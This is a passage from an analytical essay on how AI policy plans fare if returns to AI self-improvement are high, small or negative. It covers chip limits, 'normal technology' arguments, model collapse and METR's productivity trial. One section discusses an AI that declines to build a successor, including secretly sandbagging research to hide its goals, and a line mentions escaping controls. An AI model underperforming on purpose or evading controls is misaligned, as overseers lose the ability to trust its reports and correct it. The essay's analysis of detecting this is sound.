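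Limits on chips can hold back the most advanced models but can't keep older abilities scarce. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 four years from now. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and warn that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If they are right, export controls on chips can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only about that long.

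Small returns wouldn't necessarily spread power evenly. *Lossy self-improvement*, which argues that self-improvement is real but won't cause a fast takeoff, describes an oligopoly of two or three laboratories that have the best models and the resources to build the next ones. A few companies could stay at the frontier while many other organisations used systems almost as good.

### The case for treating AI as normal

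Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest account of how to plan for gradual change. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean predictable either.

They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the slower process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity did little to raise productivity until factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't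 safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road.

This argument doesn't depend on small returns. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it would hold even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that companies still have to deal with court cases, regulations and old computer systems before they can automate much, however quickly models improve.

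Slow adoption protects jobs much better than it protects people from a system that is dangerous inside the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own security test, and they could do harm without any customer adopting them. If slow adoption limited risks as well as benefits, the returns to self-improvement would hardly matter to policy.

Narayanan has also described the place of recursive self-improvement in his framework in different ways. O'Reilly quotes him as saying that he and Kapoor didn't expect its arrival to be an exception to the usual slow pattern. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is easier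 to defend because it concerns only employment, not every kind of danger.

Critics mostly accept the essay's claims about jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because a slow change could still alter human life more than any earlier invention. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the best and wisest things he has read about AI, but he thinks AI's risks are abnormal because new abilities can surprise even the developers. He thinks this justifies rules to stop companies selling some products.

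In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Their example is fuzzers, programs that look for software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more because they have better access to their own systems.

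Narayanan and Kapoor recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet, and they think AI now puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The history gives some reason to expect defenders to catch up, though not necessarily before people get hurt.

### What gains value and what loses it

When AI changes gradually, developers have time to test systems where people use them. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was less useful for detecting infections that doctors hadn't yet noticed. A trial in a few hospitals could have exposed this fault, which a laboratory benchmark would probably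 have missed.

Standards and liability also become more useful because they work through repeated correction. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety was part of the reason. In older industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, companies competed by cutting corners until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. Liability is weaker when nobody can establish which system caused the harm, and it comes too late for a catastrophe.

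Resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, matters more when dangerous abilities spread, because it doesn't require anyone to know which model an attacker will use. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments can pay security experts to find flaws in hospital and power-grid software. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have neglected such work because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Small returns would give institutions more time to do this work without making them better at it.

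Preparations for a single sudden transition, especially emergency powers, lose value. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who didn't cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order to stop a training run might do all three. There is much less reason to accept such an order if AI advances slowly enough for a legislature to act. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that governments can misjudge a technology. The US government once criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, and encryption later made online banking possible.

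Keeping the leading company's work secret also becomes less useful. Secrecy protects little if rivals will reach the same result within months, and it prevents outside researchers from studying the best models. It can also create a weakness if many products come to depend on one company's model, because a single flaw would affect them all. Computer worms similarly spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

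Preparing for a fast takeoff still has value, since a government that expects small returns could be wrong. Deciding in advance who could order a pause, and on what evidence, takes little effort. Open release is harder to hedge because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release because it promotes competition and gives defenders better tools, but they accept that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government unsure about the returns should therefore be quicker to fund hospital security than to encourage open release of the newest models.

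### Fast change without a strong software loop

AI could still transform the world quickly even if it were poor at improving its own software. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, and the main delay is training new models. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI helps make more chips, which takes longest because companies have to build new factories. If the software loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, it might be able to when combined with the chip technology loop, or with both chip loops.

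A loop with long delays can still accelerate. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the example of human population. More people had more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960, even though the later doubling required far more food. Population growth has since slowed, so even a long acceleration can end.

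A similar loop can form inside one company, since revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this loop to that of the software loop. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.4, the loop through training chips and data 0.4, and the loop through chips for experiments and AI researchers 0.3. The software loop alone is far below the threshold of 1, but the total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. The calculation assumes that investment rises in step with revenue, which would stop being true if companies ran short of electricity or investors lost patience.

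Even without acceleration, steady growth in computing power can change a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would be 36 times as large after three years and nearly 400 times after five.

Full automation of AI research could give progress a lasting boost even if the software loop couldn't sustain itself. *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up* estimates that, in this case, the first year after automation would bring 2 to 2.5 years of progress. A reader's comment shows how this might work. Suppose each software improvement helps AI researchers find another that is two-thirds as large. The improvements keep shrinking, but together they add up to three times the first one (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …).

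The comment also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally to software research, and that AI labour grows twice as fast as human labour did. Software progress then becomes 4.5 times as fast. If software and chips contribute equally to AI, overall progress becomes 2.75 times as fast. If each further improvement is only half as large as the last, overall progress becomes twice as fast. This pace would last only while companies kept adding chips.

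Another commenter thinks full automation might not speed up research at all. Today's models learn difficult new skills mainly when a company trains the next version. An automated researcher might think hundreds of times faster than a person and still have to wait months to learn from its own experiments. In that case, progress would stay slow until humans or AIs found a way for models to learn quickly, which could bring the kind of sudden jump that Byrnes predicts.

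Plans for small returns should allow for acceleration through new factories or better chip designs. If acceleration required new factories, governments would have years of warning and could limit it by controlling equipment and building permits. Better-designed chips made in existing factories would give them less warning.

### When AI help slows researchers down

Returns could also be negative. AI might slow down the people it is meant to help, models might get worse by being trained on AI output, or AI systems might decline to build their successors.

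A randomised trial by METR in early 2025 found that AI slowed down some programmers. The 16 experienced developers, working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, though METR considered the new data unreliable, partly because some developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The original trial did not test the tools of late 2026.

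A slowdown could reappear if AI added more time to reviews and repairs than it saved on writing. Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours to write by hand and two to review. With AI, it takes three hours to write, five to review and, months later, six to repair. The total rises from 12 hours to 14, but until the repairs begin, the team seems to have saved four hours.

In a September 2026 post, Narayanan writes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but these companies release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He lists poor code quality, difficult maintenance and burnout among the downsides. He also warns of a "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers produce more while science advances more slowly. AI could make this worse because researchers who consult similar models tend to have similar ideas.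 He thinks it is too early to know whether this will affect companies that rely on AI for research.

This kind of slowdown probably won't last where people can measure it, because a company can stop using AI for the tasks it slows down. It could last much longer in research whose value takes years to judge. METR's measurements at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with negative returns across the whole company, although some teams could still be losing time.

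Slower research would give society more time but would not reliably make it safer. Safety researchers use the same tools, so AI would slow them down too. The software that monitors AI agents could also contain hidden faults. A company would become safer only if it noticed the damage and reviewed its work more carefully. Doing so would also make its AI more useful and end the slowdown.

### When models learn from AI output

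In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models deteriorate when each generation learns from text that the previous one wrote. They called this model collapse. Rare information disappears first. If one document in 1,000 mentions an unusual disease, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample that omits the disease never learns about it and can't pass the knowledge on.

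Later work showed that collapse depends on how developers handle the older data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two practices in a simple statistical model. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it was ten times as large as after the first. When they added the output to the existing data instead, the error after ten generations was about 1.55 times as large and could never exceed about 1.64 times. Companies that keep their original human data can therefore avoid the worst case.

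They can also check AI output before they train on it. If a model writes a thousand programs and a computer keeps only those that pass a test, the test adds information that the model didn't have. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that training on checkable tasks explains much of AI's recent progress in code and mathematics, but doubts that it will produce every ability AI needs to improve itself. He compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone placed near its own speaker, because copies of one model that get no varied input will settle on the same ideas.

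Salvaggio supports this with an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed to use feedback and continued with approaches that clearly weren't working. This is evidence that the agents had poor research judgement, but not that training on AI output caused it. Deterioration therefore seems unlikely to last in work that a computer can check, and more likely to last in work that depends on taste or rare knowledge.

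This kind of negative return mostly causes errors that are hard to notice. Suppose a model gets 95% of common cases right and 80% of rare ones, and rare cases make up 1% of a test. If its success on the rare cases fell to 20%, its overall score would drop only from 94.9% to 94.3%. Developers might not notice until the model encountered a rare case that mattered, such as an unusual medical emergency or an opportunity to escape its controls.

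### When AI declines to build its successor

An AI might also choose not to improve itself if it couldn't pass on its goals. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) made this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that a more capable successor with different goals would be a danger to the AI. On his argument, the harder alignment is, the more reason a dangerous AI has to avoid an intelligence explosion.

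There are several replies to Salib's argument. The AI might work out how to align a successor with itself before people worked out how to align AI with themselves, or wrongly believe that it had done so. It might also expect a rival to go ahead regardless. If ten AI systems each had an independent 80% chance of declining, there would be only about an 11% chance that all ten declined. The argument applies only to AI that cares about its long-term goals and has a choice. A company whose model refused to do research could train the refusal away or use a different model.

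Current systems help when asked. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Refusal therefore seems the least likely of these causes to slow progress soon. It could become more likely if AI systems developed stable goals and understood what their successors might do to them.

An open refusal would make people safer, because it would slow development and show developers that the AI had something to protect. A secret refusal would be far more dangerous. If an AI deliberately did mediocre research, the company's records would look just like evidence of small returns. *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up* explicitly assumes that AI systems don't do this. If one did, people might plan for decades of slow progress and be unprepared when it found a way to align a successor with itself and stopped holding back.

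### How the plans compare

The table assumes that companies keep adding chips in every case, so AI still advances when returns are negative.

| Plan | High returns | Small returns | Negative returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve alignment in advance | Most valuable, because little time remains once takeoff starts | Less urgent, because researchers can learn from weaker systems | Useful insurance in case the obstacle suddenly disappears |
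| Iteration | Developers can fit in only a few rounds of correction | Works best, provided companies act on what they learn | Works only if people detect the errors that AI introduces |
| Automated alignment research | Hard to do without, but AI must speed up alignment more than capabilities | AI helps less, so people do more of the work | AI may damage the research, so people need to do or check it |
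| Slowing down | Most needed, but companies have the most to gain by cheating | Limits on chips are effective, and a company loses little by waiting | Limits on chips still work, and companies gain by dropping AI where it does harm |
| Resilience | Helps if people build it before takeoff | A main defence as dangerous abilities spread | Also protects against faulty software written by AI |

Some actions are worth taking whether returns are large, small or negative. For example, companies could measure how much AI helps their research by randomly choosing some tasks for people to do without it. The results would give early warning of high returns, and if returns were negative, they would reveal a slowdown that staff surveys had missed. If AI halves the time a task takes, doing one task in twenty without it adds only 5% to the total working time. Independent evaluators could check the results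 for signs that AI was underperforming on purpose.

Companies should also keep people in control of important steps in AI development. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on fully closed loops, in which AI builds its successors without people, rather than on how much computing power a company uses. He quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that companies shouldn't pursue it until they can do so safely. Human checks would slow a company down most if returns were high, which is also when it would most need them. If returns were negative, the checks might speed the company up by catching bad work.

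The case for better defences doesn't depend on the returns either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and they expect these measures to help however AI develops. Screening DNA orders and securing hospitals would also help in any case. Governments should start with the measures that take longest, since replacing a power grid's old software could take years even if AI progress suddenly sped up a lot.

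Finally, companies can preserve their original human data and start early on alignment experiments that AI can't shorten. The data would keep future models from learning only from AI output, and would let researchers retrain an older model if they found that a recent generation had passed on a hidden fault.
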